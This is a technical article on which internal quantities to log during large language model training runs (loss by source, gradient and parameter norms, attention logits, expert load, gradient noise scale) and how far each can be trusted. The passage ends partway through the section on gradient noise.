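# Logging the Internal Quantities of Large Training Runs, and How Far to Trust Them

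## What a training run computes and where it can be read

A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. A training run finds good values for the parameters by repeating a short cycle, called a training step, often hundreds of thousands of times. Each step processes a batch of text, computes how the prediction error would change if each parameter changed slightly, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error.

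Each training step produces far more numbers than engineers keep. They log the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the batch, and some quantities from inside the network and from the optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters. They use the log to judge whether the run is going well, since it may occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Most of the other numbers are discarded by the end of the step, and recovering them requires repeating part of the run.

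In *COCKPIT*, Schneider, Dangel and Hennig (2021) presented a debugging tool for neural network training and argued that a loss curve shows whether a model is learning but not why. They illustrated this with two runs that had virtually the same loss curve. In one, the parameters bounced between the walls of a valley in the loss, while in the other they hardly moved. Bouncing calls for a lower learning rate (the factor that sets the size of each move) and creeping for a higher one, but the two problems can't be distinguished from the curve. On a small image network, computing statistics from gradients slowed training by at most about a quarter, while tracking every quantity, including curvature, at every step made it take 21 times as long. *Spectral Lens* (2026) has since made a similar case for language models, using statistics of activations and gradients to separate effects of the batch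 size that could not be distinguished from the loss.

### One step, from batch to checkpoint

*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the team's training runs in unusual detail, and the largest is a good example. The model has 375 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for each token. In this mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Pretraining, the long first stage on general text, took 450,000 steps.

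A step begins with the batch, here 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 33.5 million tokens. No single chip can process that much at once, so the run consists of many processes, called ranks, usually one per chip. Each rank, or small group of ranks, receives its own share of the sequences. If that share is too large for the chip's memory, the rank splits it into smaller microbatches, processes them one at a time, and adds up the gradients.

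In the forward pass, the text goes through this model's 61 layers. Each layer computes new values, called activations, for every token. At the end, the network produces one score per token for each of the 250,624 entries in its vocabulary. These output scores alone total about 8.4 trillion numbers per step, or about 17 terabytes at two bytes each, so logging all activations is impractical. The loss, which is computed from the scores, is the average over all tokens of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Each rank can compute this only for its own tokens, so computing the loss of the whole batch requires a reduction, an operation that combines values from many ranks into one sum, mean or maximum.

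Activations stay in memory only briefly. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an open online book on training across many chips, shows them accumulating during the forward pass and being freed layer by layer during the backward pass, which needs them as input. To save memory, the software behind *K2-Horizon* discards the intermediate values of the feed-forward blocks sooner and recomputes them when the backward pass reaches those blocks.

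Attention logits, the scores between pairs of tokens that decide how much each token draws on the others, are rarely stored. A sequence of 8,192 tokens has up to 67 million of them in each attention head of each layer. FlashAttention, the usual routine for this calculation, computes them in small pieces in fast on-chip memory and never writes the full table to the chip's main memory. The largest attention logit is nevertheless a popular warning sign. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that reading it requires either rewriting the routine or computing the scores a second time. The paper calls both unacceptable in a large run, which seems slightly inconsistent with its remark that large runs use this monitor.

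The backward pass goes from the last layer to the first and computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. At first, each rank has a gradient for its own tokens only. These local gradients differ, and the differences indicate something about how noisy the batch is. A reduction then averages them, and the software discards the originals. In the K2 run, the averaged gradient is split into slices, with a different slice on each rank, so no chip ever holds all of it.

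The next step is gradient clipping. Each rank adds up the squares of the numbers in its slice, a reduction adds up these sums, and the square root of the total is the gradient norm, the length of the vector of all parameter gradients. If the norm exceeds a limit, 1.0 in this run, the software scales the whole gradient down to that length. *K2-Horizon* reports the norm before clipping, which is the useful one because a log of the clipped norm would show 1.0 for every clipped step, however large the original gradient was. Clipping occurred on about 1.5% of steps in the first phase of pretraining and 0.5% in the second.

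The optimizer then updates the parameters. Adam, the usual choice, keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient, *m*, and another of its squared gradient, *v*. Apart from small corrections, the parameter changes by −η · *m* / √*v*, where η is the learning rate. With the K2 settings, *m* averages over roughly the last 10 steps and *v* over roughly the last 20. Unlike the gradient, both averages are kept from one step to the next, and each rank stores them for its own slice of the parameters. The change in a parameter is not stored, so logging it requires keeping the old value to subtract.

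About every 250 steps, the ranks jointly write a checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters and optimizer state from which the run can resume. The K2 engineers delete older checkpoints as new ones are written, but usually keep one every 5,000 steps, or 168 billion tokens. With a retained checkpoint and the right batch, an engineer can recompute the activations and gradients at that step. For the steps in between, the engineer has only the log unless they replay the steps.

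### Splitting, number formats and reinforcement learning

Large models have to be split across chips because they don't fit in one chip's memory. For 16-bit training with Adam, *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* counts 16 bytes per parameter before any activations: two for a working copy of the parameter, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the parameter and eight for Adam's two running averages. By that count the 375-billion-parameter model needs about 6,000 gigabytes, and each of its chips has 141. In ordinary data parallelism, as *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) describes it, every worker still holds a full copy of all these values and processes different text. The workers average their gradients with an all-reduce, which gives each of them the complete result. In fully sharded training, each worker stores only a slice of these values. An all-gather assembles a layer's parameters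 just before the layer needs them, and a reduce-scatter averages the gradients and leaves each worker with its own slice of the average. Tensor parallelism splits the individual weight matrices, so that every chip computes part of every layer; according to *ZipCCL* (2026), an all-reduce after each block then combines the partial results. Expert parallelism places different experts on different chips. The K2 run combines full sharding with splitting both the matrices and the experts across groups of eight chips.

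Whoever writes the logging code has to know this layout. The largest activation in layer 12, if read on one rank, covers only that rank's share of the text and perhaps only part of the layer. A parameter norm read on one rank is correct under ordinary data parallelism but wrong under full sharding, although the line of code may look the same.

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its range and a mantissa that sets its precision. Shorter formats have fewer bits for the exponent, the mantissa or both.

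| Format | Total bits | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Next number after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 23 | 1.0000001 |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 1.001 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 1.008 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1.125 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

BF16 has the same range as FP32 but is much less precise. Adding 0.001 to a BF16 parameter of 1.0 gives 1.0 after rounding, so the update is lost. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that training software therefore keeps the parameters in FP32, as "master weights", and converts them to 16 bits only for the forward and backward passes. FP16 is more precise than BF16 but has a narrower range, so small gradients become zero. To prevent this, the software uses loss scaling: it multiplies the loss by a factor such as 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divides the gradients by the same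 factor afterwards. If a value overflows, the software skips the update and lowers the factor. With a factor of 2¹⁵, a gradient logged before the division is therefore 32,768 times too large, and a step that appears in the log may not have changed any parameters.

Multiplying in 8 or 4 bits is faster still. In early 2025, *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* called FP8 training experimental. NVIDIA has since pretrained *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a 550-billion-parameter model, on 20 trillion tokens with 4-bit multiplications, though it kept the last 16 layers and several other components in higher precision. A label such as "FP8 training" describes the matrix multiplications, not every stored number. The linear layers of *Puro-2B* (2026) convert 16-bit inputs to FP8 just before multiplying and return 16-bit outputs; across five model sizes, this raised the validation loss by 0.003 to 0.004 compared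 with BF16. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) multiplies in 4 bits but keeps its master weights, Adam averages and gradient sums in FP32, whereas DeepSeek-V3 kept its Adam averages in BF16. One parameter can also exist in several versions at once. For the expert weights of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the software rounds an FP32 master copy to 4 bits, then expands the result to 8 bits for computation, so a logged statistic of "the weights" is ambiguous unless the log specifies which copy was measured.

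Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining, and the model now generates the text in the batch itself, in response to prompts or while acting in an environment such as a sandbox or a search engine. A verifier or another model scores the outcome, and this score, called the reward, determines which tokens the update makes more or less likely. The step then proceeds as before, with a forward pass, a backward pass and an update. Sampling needs no backward pass, so labs run it on separate software built for speed, often with different arithmetic. *DeepSeek-V4*, for example, samples with the 4-bit weights directly, while its training code only simulates them. The sampling and training programs may therefore assign different probabilities to the same tokens. Labs can also log new quantities, including rewards, response lengths and the probabilities at the time of sampling. Engineers use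 these probabilities to calculate policy entropy (how spread out the model's choices are) and KL divergence (how far the model has moved from a reference model). The sampling probabilities need to be saved immediately, because the next update replaces the parameters that produced them. Text and rewards take up little space compared with activations, so a lab can keep them all.

### How much work a measurement adds

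The easiest quantities to log are those the training step already produces: the loss on each rank, the learning rate, the loss-scaling factor and the rewards. Logging them takes little more work than writing them down. The same is true of the gradient norm if the run uses clipping, which needs the norm anyway.

Other values, such as the norm of all parameters, the largest activation in a layer and the average size of Adam's *v*, are spread across the ranks and need an extra reduction. The arithmetic is light, but every rank has to take part, and the chips may have to wait for one another. The change in the parameters over a window of steps, which Huang and colleagues monitor, is similar. It requires no further pass through the network, but the run has to store the older copy of the parameters.

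Other quantities, such as the loss on held-out text, the gradient of a single example and the curvature of the loss, take much more compute because they need forward or backward passes that training does not run. How much extra compute a quantity needs can depend on the software. For example, finding the largest attention logit takes almost none if the attention routine stores the scores, but unmodified FlashAttention does not store them, so they must be computed again.

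Some questions take extra training to answer. NVIDIA wanted to know how much its 4-bit arithmetic was raising the loss, which it could not measure from inside the run. It branched off from *Nemotron 3 Ultra* after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched each branch to BF16 and trained it on 74 billion further tokens. The gap in training loss averaged less than 0.4%. Together the three branches used 222 billion tokens, about 1% of the main run. A longer BF16 continuation from the last of these checkpoints diverged in much the same way as the 4-bit run, which is evidence against the number format as the immediate cause of the divergence.

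### Three questions for any logged number

How far to trust a log entry depends on whether the software computed it correctly, how noisy it is, and whether it tracks the event the reader cares about. The gradient norm shows how separate these three questions are.

If a run slices the gradient over 1,024 ranks and the logging code omits the reduction across ranks, the log records the norm of only one slice. That is about a thirty-second of the true value if the slices have similar norms. The run doesn't crash, and the curve looks smooth and plausible. Even when the code is correct, the norm comes from one batch, and a different batch of 4,096 sequences would give a different value at the same parameters. A rise from 0.3 to 0.4 between two steps may therefore be due only to which sequences were sampled.

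A gradient norm can be logged correctly and look normal even when something is wrong with the run. Huang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters and deliberately degraded the precision of the backward pass through attention. In one such run, the pattern of changes in the attention parameters departed from that of a healthy run about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise. During those steps, the loss and the gradient norm were both still falling, as they would in a healthy run. Because this was a planted fault in a single run, the 4,000 steps can't be used to estimate how much warning a naturally occurring fault would give.

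## Choosing the standard quantities to log in pretraining

The loss and the gradient norm can both look normal while a fault develops, so it makes sense to log more than those two. Engineers can choose from about ten standard quantities. Each can reveal a particular kind of failure, but each can also change for harmless reasons.

### Loss, overall and by source

The overall loss for a batch of N tokens is L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ), where p(xₜ) is the probability the model gave to token xₜ. A jump, a slow climb or an early plateau in the loss can mean that training has become unstable or stalled.

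The loss also depends on which text is in the batch. It equals Σ wₛLₛ, where wₛ is the share of tokens from source s (web pages, say, or code) and Lₛ is the average loss on that source. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 on web text and 0.8 on code. If the share of code goes from 20% to 30%, the overall loss falls from 1.76 to 1.64, even though the model hasn't learned anything.

Something similar happened, in the other direction, in the largest run of *K2-Horizon*. The loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps of the first phase. The team then switched to a mix with more web text and less source code, and the loss averaged 1.10 over the next 100 steps. The team also discarded the optimizer state and restarted the learning rate from near zero, which may explain part of the jump. But the loss was still 0.98 at the end of the second phase, 8 trillion tokens later. The model didn't necessarily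 get worse, since the new mix may be harder to predict.

Logging Lₛ for each source removes most of this ambiguity. It can also expose damage to a single source, such as a set of corrupted files, that the average would hide. The loss on a small source is noisy, though. *K2-V2* (2025), the team's report on its previous model, describes a data mix in which a set of generated maths problems makes up about 0.1% of the data. Only one or two of the 1,200 sequences in a batch come from this set, so its loss means little unless averaged over hundreds of steps. The same mix also gives some documents up to ten times the normal weight, and a falling loss on this repeated text may partly be memorization.

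A second run on the same data makes the loss easier to interpret. The 3.7-billion and 36-billion-parameter K2-Horizon models were trained on identical batches at every step, as were the 7-billion and 32-billion ones. If the loss rises at the same step in both models of a pair, the batch is the likely cause. If it rises in only one, the problem is probably in that model or its hardware.

### Gradients, parameters and updates

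The global gradient norm is √(Σ gᵢ²), summed over all parameters. A very large value means the current batch is pushing the parameters hard, which may signal instability. The square of the global norm is the sum of the layers' squared gradient norms, so one layer's norm can change sharply without changing the total much. If 61 layers have equal norms and one of them triples, the global norm rises by only 6%. Logging the norm for each layer reveals this, and also shows when a layer's gradient has shrunk to almost nothing.

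It is less clear how the gradient norm normally changes over a whole run. In *K2-V2* it started low, peaked around the middle of training and then declined. The team notes that the norm usually rises towards the end, and has no explanation for the difference. A rising or falling trend is therefore weak evidence of trouble by itself. The norm is also of little use for predicting a loss spike more than a few steps ahead.

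The parameter norm, √(Σ θᵢ²), changes much more slowly. It can reveal weights that grow without limit, or a mistake in the weight decay, a small pull towards zero that most large runs apply at each step. With AdamW, the usual form of Adam with weight decay, the update is θ ← θ − η(m/√v + λθ), where λ sets the strength of the decay. In *K2-V2* the norm peaked near step 200,000 and then drifted down. That timing is plausible because, at the peak learning rate of η = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ and with λ = 0.05, decay takes about 1/(ηλ) = 133,000 steps to shrink old weights to roughly a third of their size. As with the global gradient norm, a large matrix can hide what happens in a small one.

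The ratio of update size to weight size, ‖Δθ‖/‖θ‖, measures how much each matrix changes relative to its own size. A ratio far below that of similar layers suggests that a layer is barely learning, and one far above suggests that its learning rate is too high. *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of this ratio as a warning sign to work that attributed loss spikes to uneven updates. But the ratio also changes with the learning-rate schedule, and it is huge for parameters that start at zero.

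How much information the ratio adds depends on the optimizer. Muon, an alternative to Adam, replaces the averaged gradient of each weight matrix with a matrix whose singular values are all close to 1. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's report on a trillion-parameter model (unrelated to the K2 models above), rescales this matrix so that its root-mean-square entry is about 0.2, to match typical Adam updates. Apart from weight decay, the root-mean-square change in each weight matrix is then about 0.2 times the learning rate at every step, regardless of the gradient. For such a run, the ratio gives almost no information beyond the learning rate and the parameter norm.

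### When the parameter norm stops changing

*K2-V2* reports a case where the parameter norm is hard to interpret. The 70-billion-parameter model trained for 1.25 million steps, and the team originally planned to lower the learning rate to zero along a cosine curve. When the rate fell below 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, or 1% of its peak, the parameter norm and the training loss leveled off. The team compared two endings over the last 20,000 steps. The norm went flat when the rate kept falling to zero, but continued to drift down when they held the rate at 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. They chose the fixed rate, partly because more training was to follow. They suspect that smaller rates ran into a limit of numerical precision and that the model may have stopped learning.

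A simpler explanation is that the steps had become tiny. Both parts of the AdamW update are proportional to the learning rate. Over the last 20,000 steps of a cosine schedule that ends at zero, the learning rates add up to almost 50 times less than at the fixed rate, so the norm should move far less even in exact arithmetic. Weight decay alone would shrink the parameters by 0.15% at the fixed rate and by 0.003% under the cosine schedule, and a 0.003% change would look flat on most plots.

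Precision could still have contributed, depending on how the software stores the weights and applies the decay. For a parameter of 0.02, neighbouring FP32 numbers are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart. A typical Adam update at a learning rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, so it is not lost to rounding. In BF16 the gap is about 10⁻⁴, and rounding would erase most updates even at the peak learning rate. If the run had kept its weights only in BF16, the trouble should have started much earlier.

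The decay is more easily lost to rounding. Some implementations apply it by multiplying each parameter by 1 − ηλ. In FP32 this factor rounds to exactly 1 when ηλ is below about 3 × 10⁻⁸, so the decay has no effect. For λ = 0.05, this happens once the learning rate falls below about 6 × 10⁻⁷. An optimizer that adds the decay to the rest of the update before applying it largely avoids the problem.

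The flat norm on its own is weak evidence for a precision limit. Even a perfectly constant norm wouldn't prove that learning has stopped, since the parameter vector can change direction without changing length. In the team's pilot with 257 million parameters, very low learning rates did no visible harm: decaying the learning rate to zero gave a validation loss of 2.815, against 2.845 for decaying it to 10% of the peak. Logging the share of parameters whose stored value changes in a step would help to test the precision hypothesis. That share should stay close to 100% if the steps are merely small, and drop if rounding cancels the updates. It wouldn't reveal weight decay lost to rounding, but anyone who knows the code can check the decay factor by hand.

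### Adam's second moment

Adam's second moment, *v*, follows the rule vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ². Dividing by √v keeps updates at a similar size whether gradients are large or small. But *v* lags when gradients suddenly grow, which can make the update too large. *K2-Horizon* mentions this lag as one cause of loss spikes that earlier work has proposed.

The average of *v* in each layer is the easiest to log, but its normal level differs greatly between layers. The root mean square of g/√v is easier to interpret because it is about 1 when gradients are steady and rises when *v* lags. With β₂ = 0.95, as in the K2 runs, g/√v can't exceed 1/√0.05, or about 4.5, for any parameter. With β₂ = 0.999 the limit is about 32, so readings from runs with different β₂ aren't directly comparable. When the K2 team discarded the optimizer state between phases, *v* had to build up again from zero, and a log of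 it would have shown a break unrelated to instability.

### How growing weights concentrate attention

An attention head multiplies token i's activations by the weight matrix W_q to get a query qᵢ, and token j's activations by W_k to get a key kⱼ. It then computes the logit sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the dimension of these vectors. The softmax turns the logits into attention weights aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ). *Kimi K2* defines a head's maximum logit as the largest sᵢⱼ over all pairs of tokens in the batch.

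A logit can also be written as ‖qᵢ‖‖kⱼ‖cos φ/√d, where φ is the angle between qᵢ and kⱼ. Normalization usually fixes the size of the activations entering the layer, but it doesn't limit W_q and W_k. If both matrices grow by a factor of c, every logit grows by a factor of c². In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), the maximum logits rose because the query and key norms grew, not because queries and keys became more closely aligned.

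Because the softmax is exponential, modest growth in the weights can change attention sharply. Suppose a head attends over 1,000 tokens, one with a logit of 4 and the rest with logits of 0.

| Growth of W_q and W_k | Top logit | Attention on top token | Attention entropy | a(1 − a) for top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 5.2% | 6.75 | 0.05 |
| × 1.5 | 9 | 89% | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| × 2 | 16 | 99.99% | 0.002 | 0.0001 |

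When the weights double, the head goes from averaging broadly over the text to attending to a single token. The last column is the rate at which the top token's attention weight changes with its own logit. When this rate is close to zero, hardly any gradient flows back through the softmax, so training can't easily correct the head. Large logits also magnify rounding errors. A logit near 1,000 stored in BF16 can be off by 2, which is enough to change the ratio between two attention weights by a factor of seven.

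*An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) tracks one head through such a period. Its largest logit rose from 2 to 209 over the first 60,000 steps and then to 1,144 over the next 10,000, even though the run was already limiting the growth of the weights. The top token still received only 33% of the attention at step 70,000, but its share reached 85% by step 86,000.

The delay makes sense because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. If several tokens have similar logits near 1,000, they share the attention, and adding a constant to all the logits for one query changes nothing. The maximum logit therefore measures the scale of the logits. Attention entropy, which is −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ averaged over queries, measures how concentrated the attention is. It is zero when all the weight is on one token and log n when the weight is spread evenly over n tokens. Qiu and colleagues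 credit Zhai and colleagues (2023) with proposing it as a measure of how stable attention is. Low entropy isn't always a fault, because a head may have learned to attend only to the previous token. The first token in a sequence can attend only to itself, so its entropy is zero. Comparisons are therefore safest within one head at a fixed sequence length.

### Logging and capping the maximum logit

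Moonshot trained a 53-billion-parameter test model with Muon and without a cap, and the maximum logit passed 1,000 within 15,000 steps. According to *Kimi K2*, logits that large usually lead to instability, and they are more common with Muon than with AdamW.

For the full model, the team added QK-Clip, which runs after each optimizer update. If a head's maximum logit S exceeds a threshold τ, the procedure computes γ = τ/S and, in an ordinary attention layer, multiplies that head's W_q and W_k by √γ each. For example, with τ = 100 and a maximum of 400, γ is 0.25 and both matrices are halved. Clipping doesn't change the current step's forward and backward passes. The team clips heads separately because only a few of them have runaway logits. The procedure reuses the maximum from the forward pass, so the attention routine has to return it. A lab that uses QK-Clip can therefore log each head's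 maximum logit with little extra work.

The maximum logit of the full model quickly rose to the cap of 100, stayed there, and fell to a stable range after about 30% of training. The loss had no spikes over 15.5 trillion tokens. That is consistent with the cap working as intended, but Moonshot had no uncapped run of the same size for comparison.

While a cap holds a head's maximum logit near the threshold, the logged value no longer shows how much the logit would grow without the cap. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) shows the maximum fluctuating around the threshold in a run with 400 million parameters. Logging the number of clipped heads and the smallest γ at each step provides the missing information.

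The main alternative, QK normalization, rescales each query and key to a fixed size before the product. Without further scaling, this limits the logit to √d, or about 11 for 128-dimensional vectors, but most versions include learned scale factors, which can still grow. In *QK-Normed MLA*, the logits with normalization stayed below those with QK-Clip and levelled off. In *DriveZero* (2026), however, the driving model's maximum logit was 5,125 with normalization and 995 with QK-Clip. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) found QK-Clip unstable at high learning rates in models with about 100 million parameters, while either normalization or a suitable learning rate for W_q and W_k kept the logits under control.

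No single threshold for the maximum logit works for every model. Moonshot chose 100 for a language model, *DriveZero* uses 1,000, and in *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) a healthy run crossed 30 without collapsing. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished and widely used model, reaches a maximum logit of about 4,800, and that about 27 of its heads exceed 100. These heads use certain tokens as "attention sinks", places to put attention that they don't need elsewhere, and their large logits come from constant terms in the queries and keys. A cap of 100 would alter these heads even though they work properly. Fine-tuning changed the overall maximum by no more than 1%.

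A high but stable value is therefore much less worrying than a rapid rise in one head. When logits do grow out of control, acting on the queries and keys seems to work better than adjusting the softmax. In four failing runs from *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, clipping queries and keys brought the validation loss back to within 0.01 of a healthy reference, while correcting only the softmax left it more than 4.6 higher.

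A lab whose attention routine doesn't return the maximum logit can use less compute by measuring logits periodically on a small fixed set of text, as *Controlling changes to attention logits* does. This will miss a rare extreme value elsewhere in the data, but it makes successive readings comparable. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) proposes a statistic that needs only the keys: μ = L · max ‖kⱼ‖² / Σ ‖kⱼ‖², where L is the sequence length. It is 1 when all keys have the same norm and grows when one key dominates. In 16 finished models, 99.8% of heads had a value of 5 or less. Nobody has validated the statistic during training, and it can't detect a head whose keys all grow together.

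### Activations and output logits

The root mean square of an activation vector, √((1/d) Σ xᵢ²), measures its typical size. The maximum absolute value catches single outliers, which can overflow a narrow number format while the root mean square still looks normal.

Runaway growth is easier to see before normalization, in the running sum to which every layer adds its output. Most recent language models apply RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square, before each block. Just after this division, and before any learned scaling, the root mean square is always 1 and no entry can exceed √d, where d is the number of entries normalized together. This limit is about 78 for the largest K2-Horizon model, whose vectors have 6,144 entries, and about 36 for the 32-billion-parameter model, which normalizes in groups of 1,280 entries.

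A weight norm or maximum activation is not very informative on its own. Qiu and colleagues show that the patterns of both vary by model and layer, so a threshold from one model may be useless for another. They also note that a rising norm can be a sign of healthy learning. Values are better compared with those from the same layer earlier in the run, or from a healthy run of the same design.

The mean output logit is (1/V) Σ zⱼ, where zⱼ is the network's score for entry j in a vocabulary of V entries. Adding the same constant to all the scores doesn't change the probabilities, so the loss doesn't penalize drift in the mean. A small drift is harmless, but a large one matters because of rounding. In BF16, numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, which is too coarse to distinguish tokens with similar probabilities. Unused vocabulary entries can also pull the mean down while the scores of real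 tokens stay the same, so it helps to record the largest score and log Σ exp(zⱼ) as well.

### Balance between experts

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the router can start sending most tokens to a few experts. The other experts then learn little, and the chips that hold the overloaded experts slow down the rest. The load of expert i is fᵢ = nᵢ/(kN), where nᵢ is the number of tokens it receives, k is the number of experts each token uses, and N is the number of tokens in the step. If E experts are perfectly balanced, E · fᵢ is 1 for each of them. In the largest K2-Horizon model, each token uses 8 of 192 routed experts, so a balanced expert would receive about 1.4 million tokens per step.

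The largest and smallest values of E · fᵢ in each layer are more useful than an average over layers, which can hide one badly unbalanced layer. Some imbalance is normal, because a batch with more code sends more tokens to experts that handle code. Huang and colleagues note that labs commonly add a loss term that pushes towards equal loads, and that a newer method instead adjusts a bias for each expert. Equal loads then show that the balancing works, but the router may still be choosing experts poorly.

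Load can also vary between experts without explaining their behavior. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* trained four copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on data with 35% noise, changing only the random seed, and two of the four diverged. Experts received different shares of the noisy tokens, but those shares had almost no correlation with the size of the experts' outputs.

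### What OLMo-core records

OLMo-core, the open training framework from the Allen Institute for AI, includes a monitor for gradients, activations and parameters. *Source code for olmo_core.train.callbacks.gap_monitor* shows that the monitor attaches to every named part of the network and records the maximum absolute value, mean and variance of four things: the part's output, the gradient with respect to that output, each parameter tensor and each parameter's gradient. When switched on, it records these at every step by default, and a large model produces thousands of curves.

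For parameters and their gradients, the mean and variance cover the whole tensor, even when it is split across ranks. The norm is roughly √(n(variance + mean²)), where n is the number of entries, so every layer's parameter norm and gradient norm can be calculated without logging them separately.

For activations, the monitor computes the mean and variance within each sequence, then averages them over the batch. According to a comment in the code, global statistics might be better, but this method is simpler, uses fewer resources and is "probably good enough". Averaging dilutes rare events, so if the activations explode in one sequence out of 4,096, the average variance may barely change. The explosion will still show up in the maximum, which the monitor takes over all ranks.

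The monitor can also save raw gradients over a chosen range of steps, either in full or as a small corner of each tensor. This helps when an engineer suspects a problem but doesn't yet know which statistic would show it. The monitor doesn't record Adam's averages or the size of updates, and it can't access the attention logits or attention entropy inside the attention routine.

A reasonable minimal set consists of quantities that add little overhead or that reveal failures no other quantity in the set would. The extended set is for runs that use new architectures, new optimizers, or very low precision, and for runs that are already behaving strangely.

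| Set | Quantity | Reason to log it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Overall loss | Shows divergence, spikes and stalled learning |
| Minimal | Loss by data source | Separates learning from changes in the data mix |
| Minimal | Learning rate | Explains many changes in update size and parameter norm |
| Minimal | Gradient norm before clipping, global and per layer | Shows how hard a batch pushes the model, and in which layer |
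| Minimal | Parameter norm per layer | Catches runaway weights and mistakes in weight decay |
| Minimal | Root-mean-square and maximum activation per layer, before normalization | Catches growth and outliers that could overflow |
| Minimal | Maximum attention logit per layer | Catches runaway queries and keys; a small fixed text set will do if the attention routine doesn't return it |
| Minimal, for mixture-of-experts models | Largest and smallest expert load per layer | Catches overloaded and neglected experts |
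| Extended | Maximum logit per head; with QK-Clip, also the number of clipped heads and the smallest γ | Finds the head at fault and shows growth that the cap hides |
| Extended | Attention entropy per head, on fixed text | Distinguishes concentrated attention from large but similar logits |
| Extended | Ratio of update size to weight size, per matrix | Finds layers that learn too fast or too slowly, mainly with Adam |
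| Extended | Root mean square of g/√v | Shows when Adam's second moment lags behind the gradient |
| Extended | Share of parameters that change in a step | Tests whether rounding is swallowing updates |
| Extended | Mean and largest output logit, and log Σ exp(zⱼ) | Catches drift that the loss doesn't penalize |
| Extended | Key-norm statistic μ per head | Cheap sign of a dominant key, not yet validated during training |
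| Extended | Raw gradients over a short range of steps | Allows questions that nobody thought of before the run |

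## Measuring gradient noise, curvature and single-example gradients

The standard quantities don't directly show how much of a gradient is due to the particular texts in the batch, or how large a parameter update can be before the loss rises. To measure these, an engineer has to compare gradients from different texts, or the loss at slightly different parameters. Some of these comparisons take almost no compute, while others take as much as hundreds of training steps.

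### The gradient noise scale

Let G be the average gradient over all the training data. A batch's gradient estimates G with a random error that depends on which examples are in the batch. Let S be the variance of a single example's gradient, summed over all parameters. The gradient noise scale is S/|G|², the ratio of noise to signal for one example.

Computing G exactly would take a pass over the whole dataset, but gradients at two batch sizes are enough for an estimate. Averaging B independent examples divides the variance by B, so the expected squared norm of a batch gradient is |G|² + S/B. Noise makes gradients longer on average, especially in small batches. Measuring the squared norm at a small batch size b and a large one B gives two equations with two unknowns. The solution is:

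S ≈ (|G_b|² − |G_B|²) / (1/b − 1/B)

|G|² ≈ (B·|G_B|² − b·|G_b|²) / (B − b)

Suppose the squared gradient norm is 5 at batch size 32 and 1.125 at batch size 1,024. Then |G|² = (1,152 − 160)/992 = 1 and S = 3.875/(1/32 − 1/1,024) = 128, so the noise scale S/|G|² is 128. Noise makes up 80% of the squared norm in the small batch and 11% in the large one.

McCandlish and colleagues (2018) linked this ratio to the best batch size, in a derivation that *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retraces. The derivation treats the loss near the current parameters as a quadratic and computes how much one step of plain gradient descent is expected to lower it. With the best learning rate for each batch size B, this reduction is 1/(1 + N/B) of what the exact gradient would achieve, where N is a version of the noise scale weighted by curvature. N equals S/|G|² if the curvature is the same in every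 direction. In the example, a batch of 32 achieves 20% of the maximum, a batch of 128 achieves 50%, and a batch of 1,024 achieves 89%. Going from 128 to 1,024 takes eight times as many examples per step for less than twice the progress. The batch size above which progress per step grows much more slowly than the number of examples is called the critical batch size.

In data-parallel training, computing both norms takes almost no extra work. The gradient on one rank gives the small-batch norm, and the average gradient over all ranks gives the large-batch norm. The logging code has to compute each rank's norm before the reduction. Under full sharding, it has to do this layer by layer, because the software discards local gradients as it goes. If a run splits experts across a group of chips, an expert's gradient already mixes text from the whole group, so b must be the group's batch size for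 those weights.

The estimate becomes unstable when the two norms are close, because S then depends on a small difference between two noisy numbers. The table uses the same true noise scale of 128 and adds a 5% error to the norm of the smaller batch.

| Batch sizes | Expected squared norms | Estimate if the first is 5% too low | Estimate if the first is 5% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 and 1,024 | 5 and 1.125 | 119 | 137 |
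| 512 and 1,024 | 1.25 and 1.125 | 60 | 205 |

In the second row, an error of 10% could make the norms equal and the estimated noise scale zero.

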